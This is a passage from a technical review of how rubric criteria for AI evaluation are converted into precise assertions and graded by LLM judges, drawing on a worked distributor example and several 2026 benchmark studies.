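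Criteria labelled unverifiable still pass if they meet the other requirements. This seems inconsistent with requiring the first agent to drop correctness criteria it cannot establish. An occasional unsupported criterion may be tolerable among thousands of training examples. On an exam or a supplier assessment, a person should check the criterion before anyone loses marks over it.

A task about coffee shops shows the second agent at work. The data contain 149,116 sales rows from three shops, and the task asks which products customers buy together. One draft criterion required the report to conclude that bakery goods and tea have a "lift" above 1. Lift compares how often two categories appear in the same basket with how often they would do so by chance:

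lift = (baskets with both × all baskets) / (baskets with the first × baskets with the second)

Bakery goods and tea appeared together in 7,983 baskets. Across all 116,790 baskets, chance alone would have produced about 8,680 such baskets, so customers bought the two together less often than chance predicts (a lift of 0.920). Among only the 28,904 baskets that contained more than one category, chance would have produced about 6,670, so customers bought the two together more often than chance predicts (a lift of 1.197).

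Both calculations are correct, but the two independent solutions used different sets of baskets. The agent kept the requirement that a report give both frequency and lift, but revised the criterion to accept any pair of categories with a lift above 1. Jia and colleagues do not say whether any pair has a lift above 1 across all baskets. If none does, a sound report that uses all baskets will still fail the criterion.

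When two careful solutions disagree, the converter needs to check whether the task determines the method before it picks a value. The distributor's assumptions require three points, so a converter that uses five has made a mistake. The coffee task leaves the choice of baskets open, so a converter that fixes one answer would penalise a legitimate method.

Jia and colleagues report no figures on whether graders agree more after this process. When they trained a model without using the rubrics to filter its training examples, it scored 50.0% on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, compared with 55.1% with filtering. That suggests the rubrics were good enough to remove bad examples, but it is little evidence of how many expected answers were right.

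No benchmark paper appears to have published grader agreement before and after an agent converted items such as "Is the calculation correct?" into checks based on data. *ReviewGrounder* (2026) comes close in another field, using a model to turn eight general criteria for peer reviews into a separate checklist for each research paper. The model works from the paper's text and a reference review. Every item must rest on evidence in the paper, and the reference review is used only to make sure the checklist covers the main issues. The model has to find the relevant claims and results, but it rarely has to calculate anything.

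### Writing rubrics from a software repository

Software provides better evidence on what access to the source material adds, because tests can independently show whether a program works. Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics that a model wrote after exploring a repository with rubrics that the same model wrote from the problem description alone. For one problem, the rubric written without access required a judge to check whether the patch (the proposed change to the code) modified the file containing certain HTML logic. The rubric written with access named the file, transforms.py, and the class within it, KeyboardTransform, so a judge would not have to guess which file was meant.

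To measure the effect, Raghavendra and colleagues took 500 real software problems and had another model write 16 patches for each. They picked the patch with the highest rubric score and counted how often it passed the hidden tests. With patches from the model Qwen3-32B, the chosen patch passed for 40.6% of problems, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for a perfect one. Without access to the repository, the pass rate fell by 4.0 points. With patches from a stronger coding model, it fell from 54.2% by only 1.4 points, less than the margin of about 2.2 points they give for similar results.

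Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from having a rubric at all. Exploring the repository made the criteria much more specific but improved patch selection only modestly. The benefit may be larger for items like the IQVIA interest figure, where a converter could not find the rate without the annual report.

Rubric scores also agreed fairly well with the tests. The area under the ROC curve was 0.886, which means that a randomly chosen passing patch would outscore a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. But correct patches also lost points. The patches written by human developers all passed the tests, yet their average rubric score was only 0.82. Raghavendra and colleagues found that some criteria were too prescriptive about where in the code to make the change, which is the same problem as requiring one particular set of baskets in the coffee task.

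Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tried to prevent this. They told the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could satisfy. They also removed the repository's version history so the agent could not look up the original fix, and told it only how many lines that fix had changed. They tested the rubrics on 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. Within a single task, a passing patch outscored a failing one about 83% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 89%, which seems to mix patches from different tasks.

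The precautions only partly worked. Among patches that passed the tests, those resembling the original fix still scored higher, even though the agent had never seen it. A model that works out one good solution may write criteria that favour it, so withholding the reference answer does not guarantee that a rubric will accept every correct approach.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested how stable the judge's verdicts were. They took 100 rubric items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B, and had the same judge mark each item five times. The five verdicts were not all the same for 2% of the Claude items and 9% of the Qwen items.

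The samples are small, so the gap between two items and nine could partly be luck. Because both writers had explored the repository, the comparison shows the effect of a better writer, not of access to the source material. Stability also does not show that an item is right, since a judge would mark "states a total annual benefit of £375,000" the same way every time even if the figure were wrong.

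### An expert, a model, or both

An expected answer can come from an expert, a model's calculation, or a model's calculation that an expert checks. None of the studies here compares all three methods on the same rubric items, so anyone choosing among them has to rely on separate results for each method.

Shaik and colleagues rely on experts to write each assertion and verify it against the source file. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of AI agents on business spreadsheets, goes further by having two experts who had no part in creating a task solve it independently, then comparing their solutions with the reference workbook. The experts discuss and correct any differences, and a senior expert settles any that remain.

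Errors seem to have survived even this. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had three models from different families attempt the benchmark's tasks and used the differences between their attempts to repair the rubrics. They then had AI agents review 19 of the repaired rubrics, and the agents judged the reference workbook to be wrong on 11 of those tasks. The models' attempts had already exposed a problem in all 19 tasks, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The agents may also have made mistakes. Even so, the result supports the DataPraxis rule that a reference answer is evidence and not proof.

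Models are much cheaper, and both software studies put the cost of one rubric at about 25 cents. But several converters can share a misreading, just as several judges can. Of the 19 repairs that Hasanbeig and colleagues examined, the reviewing agents judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. Some of the bad repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. If three models all mistook the five-point target for the distributor's delivery gain, their agreement on £375,000 would seem to confirm the wrong figure.

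Combining experts and models is slower than using a model alone, but it gives the expert something concrete to check. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have experts revise rubrics for office tasks, then have coding agents turn the rubric items into programs that grade the finished files. When a program's score differs from an expert's, the team investigates and corrects the cause. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, two language models drafted the scoring programs and six experts revised them in two rounds, which took about 150 hours. The experts tested the programs on work at different stages of completion, which could also expose a wrong expected answer.

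For most grading sheets, the combined approach is the most sensible default. The model does the tedious searching and arithmetic, and the expert checks the choice of inputs, where the £375,000 error arises. The expert should see the task and the record of sources together, because the figure looks plausible on its own.

An expert who cannot recalculate everything can follow the priorities in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026). Its quality reviewers look over every mark but rework only some in full. They always rework the final answer and any check tied to a trap that the task's author planted, then checks that depend on a named source or an output file. In the distributor task, the expert would start with the £275,000 total and the three-point delivery gain.

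## Wording the assertion

Once the expert has confirmed the £275,000 total, the converter has to turn it into an assertion that a judge can mark. Even with the correct total, careless wording could lead the judge to reject "about £0.28 million", which is right, or accept £375,000, which is wrong.

### True/false or graded

A true/false assertion requires a single decision from the judge. A graded item can record partial success, but each extra level adds a boundary where graders may disagree. How often they disagree depends largely on how clearly the rubric's author defines the levels.

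*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou et al., 2026) uses graded items to score financial reports such as credit reviews. One five-point item requires a report to calculate three measures of a company's earnings quality and interpret them. A report earns three points for two measures, and one point for a single measure or for measures without interpretation. Graders can count the measures, so they should usually agree. Another item, about money that customers owe, gives two points out of four for "material but incomplete analysis", which leaves graders to decide what counts as material.

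The judge model's total scores still matched a financial expert's closely. The two separately scored 120 reports on a 100-point scale, and their totals differed by 1.6 points on average and never by more than five. But each total covers many items, so disagreements on individual items may have cancelled out.

If a graded item's levels only count things, the item is equivalent to several true/false assertions. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional finance tasks, describes an item that scores a report from 0 to 4 by how many of four risk measures it lists. Four separate assertions would give the same total and show which measure was missing. True/false is enough for the distributor task, because separate assertions about the inventory saving and the extra revenue can give partial credit.

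### One fact or several

An atomic assertion tests only one thing, so a failure shows exactly what went wrong. But Wang and colleagues warn against splitting everything into single facts, which they say produces "unwieldy rubrics of 1000+ items" for complex financial tasks. They give no example of a rubric that long, and their own rubrics have a median of 43 criteria. Shaik and colleagues split compound assertions and still average about 45 per expert-level question. The tasks differ, but this suggests that a rubric's length depends at least as much on how many facts the author chooses to check as on whether assertions are split.

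Splitting an item makes sense when a response could get one part right and another wrong, and the difference matters. "£275,000" and "a year" belong in one item because a one-off benefit of £275,000 would be a different claim. Dixit and Hosseini found that splitting can also change total scores.

If one assertion depends on another, a grader can penalize the same mistake more than once. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes this problem in the Universal Verifier, a system that writes a rubric for a web task and then judges an AI agent's attempt. Suppose one rubric item requires the correct neighbourhood and another requires hotels in that neighbourhood. An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood loses points on both items, even if its hotel search was sound.

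The solution was to grade each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at that point. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname, then look up his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that mistake, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

The same problem arises in the distributor task. A response that misreads the delivery gain gets both the extra revenue and the total wrong, so it fails two of the three assertions for one mistake. An assertion that the response "adds its own two figures correctly" would reduce this to one failure. But it would give credit for a wrong total, and the DataPraxis rules prohibit correctness criteria that a response can satisfy just by being self-consistent.

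If management will act on the total, the assertion should require £275,000. If a teacher wants to know which steps a student can carry out, it is fairer for the assertion to check the addition.

Wang and colleagues add a consistency condition to some of their items, so that a later result earns points only if it is consistent with the earlier ones. Under such a rule, a response that gives £125,000 and £250,000 for the parts would get no credit for a total of £275,000.

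### How close is close enough

Deng and colleagues accept rounding differences below 0.5 percentage points, or a clearly stated valid alternative convention. In one of their cases, one-off gains equal 38.18% of a company's net profit, so a report that gives 38% passes but one that gives 39% fails.

The allowance for other conventions covers cases such as return on equity, which analysts may calculate from either average or year-end equity. The report must state its convention so that the judge can tell a legitimate choice from a mistake.

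A fixed tolerance in percentage points is looser for small figures. Half a point is about 1.3% of 38.18%, but 25% of a 2% profit margin. Amounts of money need a tolerance in pounds or as a percentage of the expected answer.

A range with round endpoints can allow more error on one side of the correct answer than on the other. In an example from the instructions to *DAComp*'s judge, the average price of a diamond is about $3,932 and the criterion accepts $3,900 to $4,000. An answer of $3,999 passes although it is $67 too high, while $3,890 fails although it is only $42 too low. Stating the expected answer and the margin is clearer, as in "£275,000, give or take £5,000".

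A tolerance can also apply to a relationship between figures. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fund report that breaks the fund's excess return over its benchmark into parts. The parts must add up to within 0.3 percentage points of the total.

The margin should be small enough to exclude answers that result from likely mistakes, which the ranges in the IQVIA question did not always do. The converter can check this by calculating the answers that the most likely mistakes would produce.

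For the distributor, using five points gives £375,000, and leaving out the inventory saving gives £150,000. A margin of £25,000 would exclude both figures and still accept "about £0.3 million". Whether that much rounding is acceptable depends on who will use the report.

### More than one correct method

Some questions have several correct answers because analysts can reasonably use different methods. In *DAComp*, experts list the valid solution paths for each part of a task and write separate rubric items for each path. The judge finds the path that best matches the response and applies only the items for that path.

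Part of one task asks how strong a company's position is in each region and market segment. A response can take either of two paths, measuring this by share of sales or by share of orders. The sales path has expected values, such as a three-year average of about 29.72% for consumers in the West region. A response that uses orders does not lose points for omitting that figure. The average task has 5.7 such parts and 12.7 paths, or just over two paths per part.

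A path has to be a distinct and complete strategy. Analysing only some provinces is an unfinished version of analysing all of them, so it does not get its own path. If it did, an incomplete response could match the easier path and earn full marks. The experts sampled responses from five language models and confirmed that the listed paths covered every method in those responses. Another model or a human analyst could still find a method not on the list.

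*DAComp* is inconsistent about what should happen then. Its rules for rubric authors give no score to a response that matches no path. Elsewhere, it describes three ways to check accuracy:

- If there is a single correct value, the rubric gives the number.
- If the calculation is well defined but there are several ways to do it, the rubric sets out the required steps in pseudo-code (an informal outline of a program).
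- If the task is too open for either, the judge considers whether the method is suitable, whether the response carries it out correctly, and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

The last approach is fairer to new methods, but the judge has to make the kind of expert judgment that conversion was meant to remove. When a grade matters, it would be better to send an unlisted method to a person, who can add it to the rubric if it is sound.

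Grading can still be reliable when a rubric accepts several paths. Across more than 7,000 rubric items in *DAComp*, the chosen judge model agreed with expert annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Weighted κ, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.83 between the judge and the annotators and 0.91 among the annotators. *DAComp* does not report how the judge would have done with only one accepted path.

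### Plain language or code

A program returns the same verdict every time it gets the same input, but its author has to anticipate the forms a correct answer might take. A program that searches for "275,000" would miss "£275k" and "£0.275 million". It would also pass a response saying that £275,000 is too low. A judge reading a plain-language assertion can handle these cases, although it may occasionally misread one.

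*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and a judge model to grade AI agents on errands that involve simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In one example, a user wants the agent to reply to her husband's email and arrange a different time for dinner. Code checks that the agent sent one reply in the right email thread. The judge model checks that the reply asks for the intended change, without requiring the wording to match a reference email.

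An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. The judges' majority verdicts agreed with human review in 92% to 100% of audited cases.

The same division works for other rubrics. Code suits properties with one correct value in a known place, such as the total in a specified spreadsheet cell. Plain language is better where many responses are equally good. If the distributor's answer is a written report, the assertion about its total should be in plain language.

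### Requirements that the task never stated

When a language model writes a rubric, it may add requirements of its own. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* calls these phantom criteria. In one task, an agent had to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by the performers. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent failed with 5 out of 9 under that rubric, but passed with 5 out of 6 under a revised rubric without those items.

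A rubric can also seem on topic but test the wrong thing. An AI agent that later revised the system's instructions added a rule against this, using the example that the number of remote job advertisements does not measure how many people work remotely. A converter could make the same mistake with the distributor's £1.25 million of freed capital.

Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote and scored rubric items in a single model call, which tailored the items to the response and made some of them too lenient.

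*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* estimates that good rubric design alone accounted for about half of the system's gain in agreement with human graders (κ), but calls this anecdotal. Over 32 experiments, κ rose from near zero to about 0.7. Even with identical instructions, it varied between 0.64 and 0.71 because the model wrote somewhat different rubrics each time.

A more controlled comparison kept each judge model the same but replaced the rubrics it had written with ones by GPT-5.2. Across six judges, κ for the rubric scores changed by −0.03 to +0.09, which suggests that which model writes the rubric matters only modestly once the instructions are good. The comparison does not test how much the instructions helped.

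Some unstated requirements are legitimate. Wang and colleagues deliberately look for professional standards that a task description leaves out. They have a model analyse real reports by people in the same occupation and keep the standards that appear in at least 60% of them. Investment research, for instance, routinely includes risk disclosures even when nobody asks for them. A converter that rewrites someone else's rubric should not add such items, but it can suggest them to the expert.

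Some requirements apply only under certain conditions. For example, a user might ask for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or to be told if there are no flights. The Universal Verifier counts the price item only if flights exist. Otherwise, it removes the item from both the points earned and the points available. Deng and colleagues instead give full credit for some items that cannot apply.

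Removing an item that does not apply can produce a substantially different score from giving it full credit. If a response earns 6 out of 10 points on the other items and a four-point item does not apply, removing that item leaves the score at 60%, while giving full credit raises it to 10 out of 14, or 71%. Removing the item is the better default, unless the grader also wants to test whether the response recognises that the analysis is impossible.

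### Fixing the text before grading

A model that reinterprets a rubric for every response may apply it differently each time. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, designed a system called RULERS to prevent this. It works in three stages:

1. **Locking the rubric.** A model turns the rubric into a checklist, with 20 items in the tests, and specifies what kind of evidence each item needs. The system then computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text, and uses the same checklist for every response.
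2. **Scoring with evidence.** A judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the response in support. The system checks that each quotation appears where the judge says it does. An item about organisation may cite a whole paragraph. If no passage can settle an item, the judge gives it lower confidence or flags it for a person.
3. **Matching the human scale.** Using 200 responses that people have already scored, the system learns how to convert the checklist results into scores on the human scale.

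In one example, a student tries to persuade readers to join a volunteer programme. The judge gives 2 for a clear position and quotes the student's recommendation to join. It gives 1 for spelling and grammar, quoting "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The final score is 4 out of 6, the same as the human score.

Hong and colleagues converted each of four rubrics three times. Only one of the 240 resulting items had no basis in the original rubric, but the evidence requirements varied considerably. For a rubric about summaries, an average of 11.7 out of 20 items needed a direct quotation, with a standard deviation of 7.2. This variation is a good reason to lock one version before grading begins.

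The tests covered all 16 combinations of four data sets and four judge models. In 14 of them, RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods did. When GPT-4o-mini graded a large set of student essays, RULERS had a weighted κ of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the next best method.

That comparison favours RULERS, because the other methods did not use the 200 human-scored examples. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and gave every method the same adjustment:

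| Material | RULERS | Best other method, also adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Summaries | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Short texts written from structured data | 0.61 | 0.58 |

RULERS still had a clear advantage on both sets of essays. The differences on the other two are within the margin of error.

Hong and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the locked checklist lowered weighted κ by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the data set. Removing the quotations lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05, and removing the step that matches the distribution of human scores lowered it by 0.04 to 0.11. Some of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the results, but the improvement did not come from fixed wording alone.

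A verified quotation shows that the words are in the response, but it does not show that they justify the mark. Locking a vague item does not make it precise. Two careful readers could disagree about whether an essay "orders reasons in a coherent progression", which is the wording of one RULERS item. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague source rubric may stay vague.

An expert should therefore approve the expected answers and wording before anyone locks the rubric. For the distributor task, the judge could quote the sentence that contains the total, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the total is an annual benefit.

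### Three versions of one assertion

The following versions show how these choices affect the distributor's total:

- **Too loose:** "The response combines the benefits of lower inventory and better delivery into one figure."
- **Too strict:** "The response states that the total annual benefit is exactly £275,000."
- **Usable:** "The response gives a total annual benefit of £275,000, give or take £5,000. A first-year total of £212,500 also passes if the response says that inventory falls evenly over the year."

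The exception in the usable version covers the timing assumption in the converter's record. Adding £150,000 of extra revenue to the lower first-year saving of £62,500 gives £212,500.

| Imagined response | Correct verdict | Too loose | Too strict | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower inventory and better delivery are worth £275,000 a year in total." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Together, lower inventory and better delivery bring in about £0.28 million a year." | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
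| "Lower inventory and better delivery are worth £375,000 a year in total." | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "Lower inventory and better delivery are worth £212,500 in the first year, because inventory falls evenly over the 12 months." | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The loose version accepts the wrong total because it doesn't include the expected answer. The strict version catches that error but also rejects a rounded figure and a reasonable alternative.

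The exception has to apply to the related assertions too. If the rubric also requires an inventory saving of £125,000, the fourth response will fail that assertion, even though the assertion about the total accepts its method. Grouping the items into paths, as in *DAComp*, avoids this. One path would contain £125,000 and £275,000, and the other £62,500 and £212,500.

The usable version can still reject a reasonable response. If the delivery improvement also builds up evenly over the year, the extra revenue in the first year is £75,000 and the total is £137,500. An expert could add that total as another exception. A broader rule could accept any first-year total if the response explains its timing and calculates the result correctly, but the judge would have to check the calculation.

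## Grading responses against the finished assertions

A judge can mark even a precise assertion wrongly. Suppose a response to the distributor task says that the plan would be worth £275,000 a year if delivery improved by three points, but that two points is more realistic, so management should expect £225,000. The response should fail because its final figure is well outside the £5,000 margin, but a judge that stops reading at the first figure will pass it.

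### What the judge can see

The simplest judge receives only the response and the assertion, usually with the original question for context. This is enough when the response is a written answer, because everything the assertion refers to is in the text.

Many AI agents produce files or take actions instead. Some judges therefore read text that software has extracted from the files, or a log of what the agent did. Both omit some information. If the distributor's answer is a workbook, the extracted text may show 275,000 in the total cell but not whether a formula calculated it or the agent typed it in. A log may not show how the finished file looks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar gap in a judge that grades websites from their code and screenshots. A screenshot captures one state of one page, so it misses a menu that opens only when the user clicks.

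A judge can also be an agent that opens the files and runs code. It could change the planned inventory level in a copy of the workbook and check whether the total changes. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, uses such a judge to inspect the tested agent's files or the state of an application. The judge grades one criterion per turn.

### Why the Office Comprehension judge never sees the source

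The Office Comprehension Benchmark uses the simplest kind of judge. The judges can work without the source document because Shaik and colleagues had experts check each assertion against it beforehand. They are instructed to use no outside knowledge, accept different wording with the same meaning, and ignore extra details.

In one worked example from the instructions, the assertion requires the response to state that a report does not present a comprehensive cybersecurity framework. The response claims that the report does present one and lists what it contains. A judge can mark the assertion false without seeing the report, because the response contradicts the assertion.

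In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how much judges depend on having the expected answer. Six inexpensive judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded AI-written answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the judges. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Without either, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks. With the rubric, more expensive models gave almost the same scores as the inexpensive ones. No people graded the answers, so the experiment is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

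Under this arrangement, a wrong assertion goes unnoticed. If the converter had wrongly set the distributor's total at £375,000, a judge could redo the sum from the inputs in the question, but the judge's instructions are only to check whether the response gives the required total. A judge could not check the rate for the IQVIA interest figure without the annual report.

Some judges overrule a supplied answer that conflicts with their own, but this makes their grades unreliable. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and asked 13 models to mark responses strictly by whether they matched the supplied answer. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. The judges often rejected responses that matched the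 supplied answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

A judge like GPT-4o is a poor safeguard against wrong assertions because it overrules them only when it learned a different answer in training. It may also overrule a correct assertion when what it learned is out of date. A judge like GPT-5 is more predictable, but it will apply a wrong assertion as written. A better judge would follow the assertion and flag possible errors separately for a person to check.

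*ShellBench* marks an attempt "unresolved" if no criterion fails but the judge finds one ambiguous, and an unresolved attempt counts as not passing. That is a cautious rule for a benchmark, but on an exam it would penalize students for the rubric's faults.

### BankerVerifierBench and Gandalf

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* compares judges that read logs, judges that read extracted text and judges that open files. Its data set, BankerVerifierBench, has 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. Tasks of this type take a banker five hours on average, and the median rubric has 104 criteria.

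An AI agent produced one set of files for each task. Two practising investment bankers independently decided whether the files met each criterion. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (κ = 0.82). A senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected some other labels. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria according to the final labels.

The researchers used a language model to sort the criteria into nine kinds of check. From these they derived three design principles for a judge:

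- **Reactive verification:** the judge decides for each criterion which files to open and what to calculate, because the wording of a criterion does not reveal every step in advance.
- **Environment alignment:** the judge works with the same files, software and tools as the agent did, but cannot alter the agent's work.
- **Domain guidance:** the judge receives general advice about the field, such as accounting sign conventions, separately from the criteria.

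They built a judge called Gandalf on these principles and compared it with three existing judges. AutoRubric, the software by Rao and Callison-Burch, read the log of the agent's actions but not the files. Archipelago read text extracted from the files the agent had changed. Agent-as-a-Judge opened files with its own tools, following a fixed workflow.

The table shows how often each judge's verdict differed from the final human label, with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model:

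| Kind of check | Share of criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Inspect visual presentation | 16.5% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| Match a literal value to the brief or source | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Confirm that required sections, files and columns exist | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
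| Trace a value across sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Check titles, headers and other labels | 9.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Check disclosures and the written argument | 5.2% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Check accounting rules | 4.6% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| **All criteria** | | **9.2%** | **10.3%** | **18.5%** | **11.1%** |
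| **Cost of grading all 24 tasks once** | | **$9.81** | **$46.73** | **$53.25** | **$80.92** |

Error rates alone can make a lenient judge look better than it is. A judge that passed every criterion would be wrong on only 33.7% of them, but it would miss every unmet one. The main measure is therefore F1 on unmet criteria, which is high only when a judge finds most of the real failures and raises few false alarms. A judge that passed everything would score 0, and one that failed everything would score 0.504.

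Gandalf scored 0.864, Archipelago 0.852 and Agent-as-a-Judge 0.702. AutoRubric scored below Gandalf too. The gap between Gandalf and Archipelago is within the margin of error, but Gandalf cost about a fifth as much. Gandalf graded half a rubric in one session and could reuse what it had already read, whereas AutoRubric resent the entire log to the model for every criterion. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, Gandalf's lead over Archipelago was much clearer, 0.892 to 0.765.

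These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much each principle contributed. When the researchers removed the domain guidance, the specialised data tools or both, F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881. They suggest this is partly because many criteria already state the expected value, as in "within ±5% of $102.1bn". A judge given that figure has less need to look anything up, which is a large part of the reason for writing it into an assertion.

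RewardKit, another judge that opens files and decides its own steps, scored about the same as Gandalf with the same models and cost 24% to 44% less. This general approach therefore seems to matter more than the details of Gandalf.

The best set-up also depends on the task. The researchers ran the same four judges on 396 criteria for personal errands, such as sending messages and booking appointments. Gandalf was wrong on 5.3%, AutoRubric on 7.6% and Archipelago on 21.8%. A log usually shows whether the agent sent a message, but text extracted from files may not. AutoRubric cost $1.43 and Gandalf cost $7.68, so reading the log could be a sensible choice for such errands.

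### Why tracing a value is harder than matching one

Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of checks that matched a literal value, 7.0% of those that recomputed a figure, and 15.4% of those that traced a value across sheets or files. Its error rate was higher only on checks of visual presentation. All four judges were wrong on at least 14% of the tracing checks.

To match a literal value, the judge finds one number and compares it with one it already has. Recomputing a figure adds inputs and a formula, either of which the judge could get wrong. To trace a value, the judge has to find the right number in two places and work out how they are connected. In the distributor's workbook, the summary sheet and the calculation sheet might both show £275,000, but if the agent typed the number into the summary, the two will stop matching when someone changes an assumption. To catch this, the judge has to check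 whether the summary cell contains a formula linked to the calculation sheet. Tracing a value through more sheets gives the judge more chances to lose track of it.

Gandalf had a slightly higher error rate here than AutoRubric and Archipelago, even though it opened the files. The gap between Gandalf and AutoRubric is only about three of the 227 tracing criteria.

A converter can make matching and recomputing easier by supplying the expected answer. It can help less with tracing, because it doesn't have access to the response's files or the links between them. If the task specifies the layout, the assertion can at least name both locations. For example, it can require the total on the summary sheet to be a formula that refers to the total on the calculation sheet.

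### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. Each time Gandalf graded the whole data set with Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly failed about 111 criteria and wrongly passed about 115. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it wrongly failed about 266 and wrongly passed about 22. The difference in F1 was within the margin of error (0.864 against 0.849), but GPT-6.1 Sol rejected about 16% of the work that the bankers had accepted.

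That might be acceptable for a safety check, where missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm, but it would be unfair on an exam. A newer model is also not necessarily a better judge. GPT-5.4 scored 0.892 in the same test, well above GPT-6.1 Sol.

The choice of model also matters more here than in Lin's experiment. Across eight models, Gandalf's F1 ranged from 0.719 to 0.895. Lin's judges had a short exam answer and usually an official answer to compare it with, while Gandalf's judges had to search through spreadsheets and presentations for the evidence.

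### How 18 models performed on RuVerBench

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tests the models without tools for opening files. It introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark with 2,458 items left after an audit removed ambiguous and uncheckable ones. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), and 843 concern logs of coding agents' work, which average 49,400 tokens.

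Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (κ = 0.808), and the researchers rechecked the evidence wherever the labels differed. The labelling and rechecking took about 500 hours of work.

The benchmark scores models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied items that a model passes and the share of unsatisfied items that it fails. Guessing scores 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding logs with 89.4. The human groups' original labels averaged 94.5 and 90.5 when compared with the final labels. This comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because the final labels came from their own work. The best models appear about as accurate as a trained annotator, but the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, was barely better than guessing on research reports.

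The researchers found two common types of error. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence. For instance, one item required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a finding about industry diversification. The judge passed a row that had other information about the study but lacked those fields. In the second, the judge adds requirements to the item. Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer describing GitHub's filter for copied public code as failing because it did not explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution.

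Changing the judge's instructions did not reliably help. Telling the judge to pass an item only when the evidence was explicit and complete raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests used only a fifth of the items, so the exact figures are uncertain. But an instruction that helps one model can harm another, so anyone who changes the judge model should test the instructions again.

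### Grading several items in one call

Putting several items into one call takes less compute because the model processes the response only once. But one verdict may influence another, which researchers call the "halo effect". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests for this reason.

On RuVerBench, the effect of grading several items in one call depended on the material. With four items about a research report per call, the accuracy of the six models tested changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. Some lost more with three items than with four, which suggests that the differences are partly noise. With five items per call on coding logs, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4. The evidence for each item may be scattered across a long log, and the model has to keep track of several searches at once.

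Gandalf handled groups of criteria much better. Its F1 was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4, at costs of $9.87, $25.72 and $71.85. This is probably because an agent can return to the files for each criterion, whereas a judge in a single call has to answer everything at once. Groups of about 16 seem reasonable for a judge that opens files, but one item per call is safer for a judge that reads a long log.

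### Majority voting

A judge may give different verdicts on the same item when asked twice. Developers can ask it several times and take the majority, but this helps only if each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. If the judge is right with probability *p* each time, the majority of three independent verdicts is right with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

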